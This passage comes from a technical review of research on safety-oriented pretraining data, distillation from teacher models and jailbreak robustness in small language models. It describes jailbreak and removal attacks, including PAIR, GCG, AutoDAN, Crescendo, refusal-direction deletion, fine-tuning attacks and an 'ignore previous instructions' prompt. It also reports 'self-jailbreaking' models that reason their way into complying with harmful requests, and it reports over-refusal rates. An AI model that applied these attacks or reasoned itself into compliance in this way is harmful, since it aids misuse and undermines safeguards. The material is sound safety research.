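Each step is uncertain because there is only one figure for each corpus. The rough estimate taken earlier from Chang and colleagues' 150 models puts the standard error of the difference between two single models at about 4.9 points. The first three steps, of 5.2, 8.5 and 5.1 points, are each between one and two standard errors. Their total of 18.8 points is nearly four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance unless the mathematics fine-tuning adds a lot more noise.

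Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by more. Moral education was also added last and retold the content of the dialogues, so its effect without them is unknown.

The baseline corpus already contained synthetic text, the Cosmopedia textbooks, so the experiment tests safety text, not synthetic text in general. It has no control in which the same Llama model rewrites the same pages without safety instructions, so some of the gain from rewriting could come from cleaner or more conversational prose.

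### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam decoding

The last row of the table involves more than a change of data. Maini and colleagues inserted copies of a special token at random positions in unsafe pretraining text, equal in number to 5% of the text's length. They never put the token in safe text, so the model learned to predict it mainly when the surrounding text was harmful. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest ASR.

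A decoding method called SafeBeam then uses the tag while the model writes its answer. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations and extends each by one token at a time. SafeBeam also computes the probability that each candidate's next token would be the tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the rest. Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 40%, 30%, 5% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most likely continuations, and ranks the other two by likelihood.

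The fall from 20.0% to about 8% thus reflects both tagged pretraining text and a different way of generating answers. The instruction tuning also changed slightly to include some tagged examples. The full benefit depends on keeping the new decoding method, and someone who has downloaded the weights can switch to ordinary decoding.

Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tag has to appear in pretraining. A model with standard pretraining that saw the tag only in instruction tuning had an ASR of about 30% after the mathematics fine-tuning. This suggests that adding the tag late isn't enough, but the two models seem to differ in more than when they first saw the tag. The model with the 8% ASR was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which had lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tags.

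Adding safety text to pretraining reduced harmful completions even before refusal training. When Maini and colleagues gave base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, the standard model produced harmful completions 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model did so 11% of the time.

### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same datasets and varied when models first received safety text. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models received safety text from the start. Others began with only safe web text and received safety text after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Sam and colleagues ran the experiment with and without harmfulness tags.

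According to the abstract, earlier interventions generally make models more robust, but the detailed results are less simple. The table shows the starting point that worked best in each test.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After refusal training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized suffixes | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

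With ordinary decoding, starting at 0% was never clearly the best choice. The abstract's conclusion holds better if "early" includes a start at 20% or even 60%, which is how Sam and colleagues sometimes use the word. The most consistent result is that some safety text was better than none. Models that trained only on safe text gave the most harmful completions before post-training, consistent with the poor results of filtering alone.

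The optimized suffixes are the only jailbreaks in this experiment. Sam and colleagues searched for a new suffix against each model, which makes the test fairly demanding. Under ordinary decoding, the timing of safety text made no visible difference. A developer who released the weights would have little reason to expect that adding safety text earlier would protect against this attack.

A later start also meant less safety text. The model that started at 60% saw roughly 40% as much as the model that started at 0%, yet it did at least as well on some tests. That would be surprising if safety text helped only by adding more practice at refusing. But the error bars come from repeated sampling of answers, not from repeated pretraining, so small differences between starting points could be due to chance.

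All the models that received safety text kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't conflict with Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that a short window of safety text helped only when it came last. Nobody has tested a model trained on Maini and colleagues' safety text for the first half of pretraining and on ordinary text for the second.

Sam and colleagues also tested the idea that safety text gives a model a clearer concept of harm. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones using the models' activations. The classifiers did slightly better on models that began training on safety text earlier, and the improvement was larger when the text included tags. But the models with the clearest separation between safe and unsafe pages did not give the fewest harmful answers under ordinary decoding. This fits the earlier evidence that models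 represent harmfulness and refusal separately. SafeBeam depends directly on recognizing harmful text, which may be why it usually benefited from starting safety text earliest.

### Moral commentary inside documents

Synthetic Persona Pretraining, by Minder and colleagues, leaves harmful documents as they are and inserts a short first-person reflection. A Qwen model writes the reflection after reading part of the document, based on a "constitution" of 35 moral principles. The reflections average 53 tokens, and those on harmful documents explain what is wrong with the text. About 10% of documents get a reflection. Half of the annotated text is harmless, so that the model being trained doesn't link moral reasoning only with harmful content.

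Each reflection comes after the same marker that later opens the assistant's turn. This is meant to teach the model one particular speaker's values during pretraining, so that post-training only has to make the assistant speak as that character.

Minder and colleagues first tested reflections in their preliminary experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models. Including reflections throughout pretraining produced the 1.7% average ASR mentioned earlier. This was a 63% relative reduction from the baseline, but only about 3 percentage points in absolute terms.

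The full paper has harder tests. Minder and colleagues used eight benchmarks and counted an attack as successful if any of five sampled answers was harmful. They also added PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers, with up to 12 attempts. At the same 1.7-billion scale, the average ASR of the five pretraining variants now ranged from 13.9% to 19.4%. Even the gap between the best and worst variants is only

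(19.4 − 13.9) / 19.4 ≈ 28%

of the worst rate, well short of 63%.

Among Minder and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, all the variants with reflections had a lower average ASR than the baselines, by about as many percentage points as at the smaller scale. Reflections generally helped most against strong attacks, but PAIR, the most effective attack, was an exception. It succeeded on 45% of requests when averaged over all the variants, which is the least encouraging result and the most relevant one for a determined attacker.

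The preliminary and full results also differ on timing. In the preliminary experiment, adding reflections throughout pretraining gave better protection than adding them only at the end. In the full paper, adding them only at the end worked as well or better against jailbreaks. Starting early helped with moral dilemmas in which one option was, for example, deceptive or power-seeking. The 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout chose such options 18 percentage points less often than the baseline, but the difference was only about 2 points at 1.7 billion. Adding reflections early may affect a model's choices more than its refusals.

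Minder and colleagues also found that models trained on reflections from the start had no clear advantage after the chemistry fine-tuning described earlier, which badly eroded every model's refusals. By contrast, Maini and colleagues found that their safety pretraining halved ASR after mathematics fine-tuning. The chemistry fine-tuning may have been harsher, or refusal dialogues may protect refusals better than moral commentary does. Testing both kinds of pretraining with both kinds of fine-tuning would separate these explanations.

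Someone with the weights can remove the protection more directly. Minder and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from each model using the method of Arditi and colleagues. Every model became vulnerable, and the models with reflections lost the most protection. Moral commentary by itself made the loss larger, possibly because clearer training gives the model a cleaner refusal direction, which is easier to find and delete. Combining several safety interventions may help refusals survive this attack.

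Writing the reflections also takes a lot of compute. Annotating 51.4 million documents took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain one 3-billion-parameter model. The extra compute would matter less for a larger model or for a developer who reuses the annotated corpus.

### Regular safety judgments

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues propose Safety Reflection Pretraining, which inserts short assessments of the preceding text's safety at regular intervals, so the model learns to assess safety as part of predicting text. If this ability carried over into conversations, the model could detect partway through an answer that the answer had become harmful. That would address a weakness Qi and colleagues identified, that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens.

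Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu. Their method made the models better at classifying text as safe or unsafe and substantially lowered the success rates of prompt, decoding and fine-tuning attacks. The last result is important because the moral commentary of Minder and colleagues gave no clear protection against fine-tuning attacks.

In MedSafetyWorld, the artificial world of drugs and effects described earlier, safety judgments were clearly better than filtering or rewriting the data at preventing the model from giving harmful answers it had inferred from safe text.

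This makes sense because the judgments don't depend on removing every fact that could contribute to a harmful answer. The model can learn to object to the conclusion regardless of how it reached it. But MedSafetyWorld defines harm precisely, so correct judgments are easy to write. Web text is harder to judge, and a language model that writes millions of judgments will make mistakes, which could teach the model being trained to refuse too little or too much.

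### Do these models refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues give differing accounts of over-refusal. In the introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness", but in the results they write that safety pretraining doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness, and they describe their model as more helpful on harmless requests that look harmful. They base the more favorable account on a test of 300 such requests, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to separate full and partial refusals from answers that complied.

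Minder and colleagues later tested the released model, SafeLM, on two other sets of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, and it refused 33.2% of them. Their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. SafeLM also had a lower attack success rate than those models, so some of its apparent safety could come from refusing more prompts in general.

Most of SafeLM's over-refusal seems to come from its post-training. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but the attack success rate rose. When they held post-training fixed, their models with and without reflections refused similar numbers of harmless prompts. Comparing finished models can therefore mislead developers about the effect of the pretraining data.

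Sam and colleagues found that an earlier start slightly reduced unnecessary refusals under ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, it slightly increased them but made compliant answers more helpful. These tests used Alpaca, a dataset of mostly ordinary requests. A model could do well on it and still refuse a novelist's question about poison, so the result is weaker evidence than a test with borderline prompts would provide.

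### Better refusal training or just more of it?

Safety text in pretraining might change the base model so that the effects of the same refusal training last longer, or it might only act as extra refusal training that starts earlier. In the second case, a developer might get the same benefit by adding more examples to post-training, without the cost of a new pretraining run.

Some of the evidence suggests that safety text in pretraining acts as an early start to refusal training. The refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues added are very similar to post-training examples, and their base model already avoided many harmful completions before any post-training. In Minder and colleagues' preliminary experiment, the benefit of moral commentary depended on format. When the assistant's turn began with the same marker in pretraining and post-training, reflections lowered the ASR by about 60%.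 With a different marker in post-training, the ASR was 8% higher than the baseline's. A deep change in the model's attitude to harm should not disappear when one marker changes, so this looks more like a learned response to a familiar cue.

Other results are hard to explain by extra refusal practice alone. Minder and colleagues found that reflections giving reasons for refusing protected against jailbreaks less well than ordinary moral commentary. They also removed every post-training example that cited a given principle. The model pretrained with reflections still cited that principle at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the baseline never did. Pretraining clearly contributed something that post-training didn't, although citing a principle is much easier than resisting an attack.

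In the closest existing control, Minder and colleagues raised the share of safety data in post-training from 0% to 60% of the examples. The attack success rate fell sharply at first but little beyond 5%. Models with reflections had a lower rate than the baselines at every share, so adding more post-training examples of the same kind did not close the gap.

However, this control doesn't match the amounts of text. The reflections came to about 2.7 billion tokens, roughly 19 times the 145 million in the entire standard post-training set. A better experiment would fix the total amount of safety text and move part of it from post-training to pretraining, as Feng and colleagues did with music. If the model with earlier safety text kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning, the timing would matter in its own right. The amount would explain the benefit if the models ended up equally robust.

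The wording of post-training answers can matter more than the pretraining data. Minder and colleagues compared two post-training sets with identical prompts, one with the original answers and the other with answers rewritten to express the values in the constitution. For the 3-billion-parameter model that saw reflections throughout pretraining and again at the end, the rewritten answers lowered the attack success rate from 39% to 12%. Much of that gain did not require safety text in pretraining. At 1.7 billion parameters, every variant had an attack success rate of at least 35% with the original answers and less than 20% with the rewritten ones.

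Neutral synthetic text would be another useful control. When Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with plain summaries of the documents, resistance to jailbreaks still improved slightly. Some of the benefit credited to moral content may therefore come from adding clean, machine-written text after the assistant's marker. The improvement could also be chance, since they pretrained only one model per variant and their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

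Repeating the runs is practical at small scale. Minder and colleagues used about 790 GPU-hours to pretrain one of the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The sixteen runs suggested earlier, eight on the corpus with reflections and eight on the corpus without, would take about 12,600 GPU-hours in total, the same as pretraining two of their larger models.

The attacks should also target the particular intervention. In the preliminary comparison, SafeLM did especially badly against persuasive prompts that presented harmful requests as educational. Minder and colleagues suspect that rewriting harmful pages as lessons taught the model that educational discussion of a harmful subject is acceptable. When they tested their own models with a plain transcript containing five harmless questions and answers instead of the usual conversation format, the refusals of every 3-billion-parameter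 model broke down, and those of the models with reflections weakened the most.

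## Learning from a teacher model's outputs

Language models wrote most of the safety text in those experiments, so the models pretrained on it were partly learning from a teacher. Developers also use teachers for other purposes, such as making a small model better at mathematics. Most of the evidence suggests that a student refuses harmful requests less reliably than its teacher, even when the teacher is well behaved. Models that already refused harmful requests usually refused them less often after researchers fine-tuned them on a teacher's outputs. In one case this happened even though the outputs included thousands of refusals.

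These experiments test whether existing refusals survive more training. They provide much less evidence about models that learn from a teacher before their refusal training.

### Four kinds of distillation

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs or token probabilities. How the student can learn the teacher's refusals depends on what it copies and when.

In pretraining on teacher-written text, the student learns to predict documents that the teacher wrote, as Microsoft's Phi models do with synthetic textbooks. The student sees refusals only if the documents contain them. Maini and colleagues deliberately included refusals, but a textbook chapter on photosynthesis has none. If the teacher declines to write a chapter on nerve agents, the resulting gap in the corpus may leave the student knowing less about them, but it doesn't teach the student to refuse questions about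 them.

Google pretrains some of its Gemma models on a teacher model's token probabilities, a method that can use text from any source. The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities by minimizing the KL divergence. Qi and colleagues used the same measure to compare chat and base models.

Suppose the teacher assigns a 90% probability to starting a refusal after a harmful request and 10% to "Sure". A student trained on these probabilities learns both the tendency to refuse and the remaining tendency to comply, whereas a single written answer contains only one of the openings. However, most web text contains no harmful requests, so the teacher would rarely refuse. Where the text does include a harmful answer, a teacher whose refusal training is shallow, in Qi and colleagues' sense, would favor a refusal for the first few tokens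 and then predict the rest much as a base model would. The student would presumably learn that weakness too.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a teacher's refusal behavior passes to a student through either kind of pretraining, except in experiments that deliberately add refusals to the text.

Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers is a common form of SFT. The training data contains refusals only if some of the prompts are harmful and the teacher refuses them. *DUET* (2026) shows that refusals can pass to a student during fine-tuning. An instruction in the teacher's prompt made it refuse questions about Harry Potter, and the student learned to refuse them without the instruction. A prompt telling the teacher to ignore previous instructions raised its score on the forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the untreated model's 40.0. The student's score rose only from 6.0 to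 7.3, because its refusals were in its weights and didn't depend on an instruction that could be cancelled.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also teaches the student to write out its reasoning before it answers. The student learns the teacher's refusals if the traces include reasoning about whether to help, which traces about algebra don't. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that, in a Llama model trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whether the model refused some prompts depended on the first sentence of its reasoning.

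### Copying a teacher's safe answers

Models that refuse a harmful request in English may comply when they get it in Bengali or Swahili. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to fix this by distillation. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. They fine-tuned three chat models on its answers to about 28,000 safety prompts in ten languages. They tested the fine-tuned models on 3,150 prompts from another dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

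| Student | Before distillation | All teacher answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The small change for Llama could easily be chance, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across several random seeds. Small model size doesn't fully explain the damage, because a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also got worse, by 6.8 points.

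A judge model classified 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which engage carefully with a sensitive subject such as a controversial historical event. A student that copies boundary answers may learn to engage without learning the judgment that kept the teacher's answers safe. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary answers, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before distillation. Removing them also shrank the dataset, so training on a random subset of the same size would be a useful control.

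Boundary answers can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma still became more than twice as unsafe when it trained only on simple refusals. All three students also lost about 5 to 8 points on the GSM8K math problems, and the losses were similar after the boundary answers were removed. The fine-tuning seems to have done some general damage too.

Better fluency explains part of Qwen's result. After distillation, Qwen gave fewer nonsensical answers in Swahili and Javanese, and its unsafe answers increased by a similar amount. A model that becomes more fluent in a language can look less safe simply because its harmful answers now make sense.

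Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which distilling on a teacher's token probabilities caused about 50% more loss of safety than distilling on its written answers. Token probabilities might be expected to transfer refusals better because they contain more information.

### Distilling on harmless data

Most distillation is done for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers. Each student had a larger teacher from the same family. The training loss gave equal weight to predicting the human answers and matching the teacher's token probabilities.

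They also varied the chat template, the set of special markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. Some students trained on content with the markers and others on the same content as plain text, but the main tests always used the markers. The table gives the ASR on two benchmarks, including for students that learned from the human answers without a teacher.

| Student and test | Before | Human answers, chat template | With teacher, chat template | With teacher, plain text |
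|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Distillation with the chat template raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every row, and using plain text instead reduced the increase. But in four of the six rows, adding the teacher changed the ASR by at most about 2 points compared with training on the human answers alone. Most of the increase in those rows is the usual weakening of refusals from benign fine-tuning. The teacher made a clear difference only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma.

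Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models associate the chat markers with refusing, and that training on thousands of compliant answers after those markers weakens the association. The students' activations fit this idea. The cosine similarity between each student's refusal directions before and after distillation was between 0.53 and 0.75 after training with the chat template and at least 0.97 after training on plain text, where 1 means the direction did not change. Minder and colleagues had similarly found that moral commentary in pretraining helped only when post-training used the same marker.

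They also conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their results don't clearly support this. Llama's ASR on HarmBench was 13.4% when only the student used the chat template and 11.4% when only the teacher did. Both rates are far below the 29.8% and 39.8% they measured when teacher and student used the same format. This may be because a student learns less from a teacher that reads the text in a different format.

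Training on plain text also has drawbacks. The students improved less at following instructions, scoring about 24 to 25 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with about 29 to 30 for those trained with the chat template. When the test prompts had no chat markers, the Gemma student trained on plain text was also less safe, with an ASR of 34.8% on HarmBench, compared with 17.8% before distillation and 27.6% for the student trained with the markers. Someone who downloads a model can choose the prompt format, so plain-text distillation protects open-weight models less than the main results suggest.

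### One teacher or several

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also used the Dolly instructions, but varied the source of the answers. One dataset kept the human answers, while others had answers from a single Llama model or from a mixture of Llama and three models from other companies. The teachers were small (7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) or large (400 billion or more). The students were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1.

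A judge model rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5 when the harmful requests came with jailbreak templates.

| Source of the fine-tuning answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| Humans | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| One small model | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Several small models | 59.4% | 39.6% |
| One medium model | not tested | 21.9% |
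| Several medium models | not tested | 28.8% |
| One large model | not tested | 30.1% |
| Several large models | not tested | 50.8% |

A mixture of small teachers did less damage than a single small teacher, but mixtures of medium or large teachers did more damage than a single teacher of similar size. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give the student conflicting signals about what to refuse. The mixtures also differ in their teachers' writing style and training, so the number of teachers may not be the cause. Only the 70B student was trained on medium and large teachers' outputs, so it isn't clear whether the reversal depends on the size of the student.

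In one case, the 8B student's small teacher was the same Llama model, so the student trained on its own answers to ordinary instructions. Those answers could hardly have taught it new unsafe behavior, but its rate of harmful answers still rose from 38% to 66%. Distillation can therefore erode refusals even without a badly behaved teacher.

Without a jailbreak, training on synthetic answers did far less damage than training on human ones. The 8B model gave seriously harmful answers to 1.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 2% to 4% after training on synthetic answers and 47% after training on human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human writing changes the model more because it differs more from the model's own writing. A developer who tested only without jailbreaks would conclude that synthetic data was almost harmless and would miss most of the damage that shows up with them.

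### Reasoning-distilled models and their starting points

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a group of smaller models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this teacher model gave unsafe answers to more than 20% of safety test prompts without the external risk-control system that DeepSeek adds to its own service.

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter distilled model with Llama 3.3, its starting point. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of harmful requests, from 27.1% to 22.3% on requests for help with cyberattacks, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to misuse a code interpreter. In a phishing test, it fell from 4% to zero. When both models responded unsafely to a request from the broad set, the distilled model's answer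 was generally more helpful to the person asking.

Estimates of the loss in safety vary widely. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matching chat models and found that the distilled models' safety score fell from 80% to 20% on one set of adversarial prompts. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that six R1-distilled models lost only 2.17% in accuracy at identifying risky content in Chinese, and that added safety training more than reversed the loss. The two tests measure different things, because a model can recognize harmful content and still help to produce it.

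Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this combination. Models with an ASR below 5% before reasoning training had rates of 60% to 95% afterwards on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Their judge graded harm from 1 to 5, and they counted any score of 2 or more as a success, which raises the rates. But when asked, the models still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. Many of them justified complying in their reasoning. When asked for ways to steal credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses.

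Some of these models had learned to reason only through reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar tasks, so reasoning training can erode refusals even without distillation from a teacher's traces. Yong and Bach prevented this in one model by adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training data. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

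Distillation also doesn't affect every student model's refusals in the same way. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that it raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's attack success rate from 7.9% to 58.6% when attackers added text imitating the start of a reasoning trace to the request. But it made two Qwen models somewhat more resistant to the same attack. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, was a base model without chat training, so it had little refusal behavior to lose and could learn some from its teacher.

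Two details make the Llama result less certain. The comparison was with Llama 3.1, but Zhou and colleagues say the distilled model started from Llama 3.3. The scoring also counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, which gives reasoning models an extra way to fail.

If ordinary reasoning traces erode refusals, developers can train on traces of reasoning about safety instead. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven teachers reason through harmful requests with the relevant safety policies in the prompt. They then removed the policies and fine-tuned six small chat models on the reasoning and answers. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students weren't consistently safer. Small teachers could also weaken a student's general ability, and one 14-billion-parameter student lost about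 half of it when its teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters.

Pathmanathan and Huang trace the remaining unsafe answers to the student's training before distillation. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its activations were closer to those of the original chat model. They sampled eight answers per request and chose the one whose activations were least like the original's, which lowered the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. This is a correlation, and it has a less interesting explanation, which is that distillation taught these students to reason about policies and refuse, so when an answer doesn't do so, its activations will naturally be closer to the original model's. Still, it suggests that a student's earlier training still influences its behavior after it learns to imitate a safer teacher.

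### Starting from random weights

The clearest evidence on students that start from random weights concerns abilities rather than refusals. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. They pretrained another model on the English text alone, then trained two students to match its token probabilities. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

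Both students behaved almost exactly like the English-only model, even on Korean text. When Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started as the bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the English-only model. So training a student to match a teacher's outputs can hide an ability that is still in the student's weights, while a student that starts from random weights never acquires it.

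A developer who already had a perfectly filtered model wouldn't need this method, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with more realistic teachers, whose unwanted ability they had suppressed with standard unlearning methods. These teachers relearned Korean quickly, but fresh students trained on their outputs relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data. The same was true when the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

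Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise.

α sets how much of the original model the method erases. At 0, the model is unchanged. Larger values give better protection but take more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as full retraining on filtered data, used 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Results were weaker when the method unlearned dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model resisted relearning better, but its general knowledge scores fell by almost 5%. Other unlearning methods offered similar trade-offs.

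A fresh student could still learn dangerous knowledge from a refusal-trained teacher. Lee and colleagues' teachers predicted Korean badly wherever it appeared, but a refusal-trained teacher mainly refuses when someone asks for dangerous information. It would still predict the next word of a chemistry paper well, and its student could learn the chemistry from those predictions.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

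Results from aligned students don't carry over directly to synthetic pretraining, mainly because the order of training differs. An aligned student has already learned to refuse before it trains on the teacher's text, so the text can weaken its refusals. In synthetic pretraining, the student trains on the teacher's text first and learns to refuse afterwards. Whether the same text does harm could therefore depend on when it is used. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, synthetic textbooks used just before refusal training did no visible damage.

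Fine-tuning also usually involves less training than synthetic pretraining. The experiments with Dolly and with o1-mini's safety answers each used fewer than 30,000 examples and mostly trained only small sets of added weights, while synthetic pretraining can involve billions of tokens and trains all the weights. A 10-point rise in ASR after fine-tuning therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of pretraining on similar text, which might even lower ASR.

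Student models can learn the refusals they see, so a synthetic corpus that includes refusals will probably affect the base model, as it did for Maini and colleagues. A corpus without refusals gives the student no direct examples of refusing, however safe its teacher is. The results on templates also suggest that synthetic conversations containing the assistant's own markers could affect later refusals more than textbooks do, although nobody has tested this with refusal training afterwards.

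The fine-tuning results are more useful for interpreting finished models. If a developer distills reasoning into a model after its refusal training, the model may refuse poorly because of the distillation rather than its pretraining data.

A direct test of synthetic pretraining would use two versions of one teacher model, one with refusal training and one without. Each version would generate a pretraining corpus from the same prompts. Researchers would pretrain several fresh students on each corpus and give all of them identical refusal training. They would then fine-tune the students on the same harmless data and measure whether those pretrained on the refusal-trained teacher's corpus kept more of their refusals.

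## Released models: the Phi family and its web-trained peers

Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on filtered and machine-written text. In a survey of 59 small chat models, the Phi models resisted jailbreaks better than most. But some models from Google and Meta did about as well without Microsoft's data. Microsoft also repeatedly attacked and retrained its models before release. Post-training can change a model's attack success rate by more than the gap between Phi and most of its peers. The Phi models are therefore weak evidence that curated or synthetic pretraining strengthens refusals.

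### How Microsoft pretrained Phi-3 and Phi-4

Microsoft pretrained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on 3.3 trillion tokens in two phases. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the first phase used mostly web text, filtered by educational level, to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined a more heavily filtered subset of that text with synthetic text meant to teach reasoning and specialized skills. Microsoft describes this filtering in terms of usefulness, not safety. For example, it removed pages about the result of a single football match to leave a small model more capacity for reasoning.

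Most of Phi-3's pretraining text came from the web, so calling it a model trained on synthetic textbooks would be misleading. According to Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, most of the training tokens were used in the first phase, which drew mainly on web text.

Phi-4 depends much more on synthetic text. It has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft pretrained it on about 10 trillion tokens from these sources:

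| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web text | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

At least 55% of the tokens were therefore machine-written. Abdin and colleagues produced this text by having language models turn passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks. In some cases a model then criticized and revised its own drafts.

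Phi-4's developers also wanted its synthetic text to resemble the answers a chat model gives. If a fact appears only in web forums, they argue, the pretrained model will treat it as unlikely to come up in a chat, and rewriting it in a language model's style makes it easier for the model to use. Phi-4's pretraining text therefore differs from web text in both format and content, and any effect on refusals could come from either.

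Phi-4-mini is the same size as Phi-3-mini. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a 5-trillion-token corpus that reuses Phi-4's synthetic text. It also describes an improved classifier for data quality, which covers toxicity among other properties.

Microsoft later added several reasoning models to the family, and VentureBeat reports on a 15-billion-parameter version that also processes images. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4, and according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the fine-tuning data included safety examples already used for Phi-4. Comparing those two models could show whether refusals survive reasoning training, but not how pretraining affects refusals, because both models had the same pretraining.

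### A survey of 59 small models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 chat models from 15 families, all with 5 billion parameters or fewer. They used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories such as fraud, malware and health advice. They asked each question directly and also with 11 kinds of jailbreak:

- Three methods reword the request. One inserts it into templates that people wrote, one has a language model rewrite it persuasively, and one, PAIR, keeps rewriting it in response to the target's answers.
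- Two methods optimize a whole template. AutoDAN mutates existing jailbreak templates, and SimpleAdaptive adds a searched suffix to an elaborate template. Both need the target's output probabilities.
- Five methods, including the widely used GCG, optimize a suffix with the help of the target's internal gradients.
- One method, Crescendo, starts with a harmless conversation and gradually steers it towards the harmful request.

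The HarmBench classifier scored the answers. 37% of the models gave harmful answers to direct questions more than half the time. Across 12 attacks, including direct questions, 61% of the models had an average attack success rate (ASR) above 40%.

The table compares the Phi models with others of roughly similar size. It averages the results within each group of attacks.

| Model | Direct | Reworded | Optimized template | Optimized suffix | Multi-turn | All 12 |
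|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 14% | 40% | 52% | 24% | 37% | 33% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 20% | 41% | 55% | 28% | 41% | 36% |
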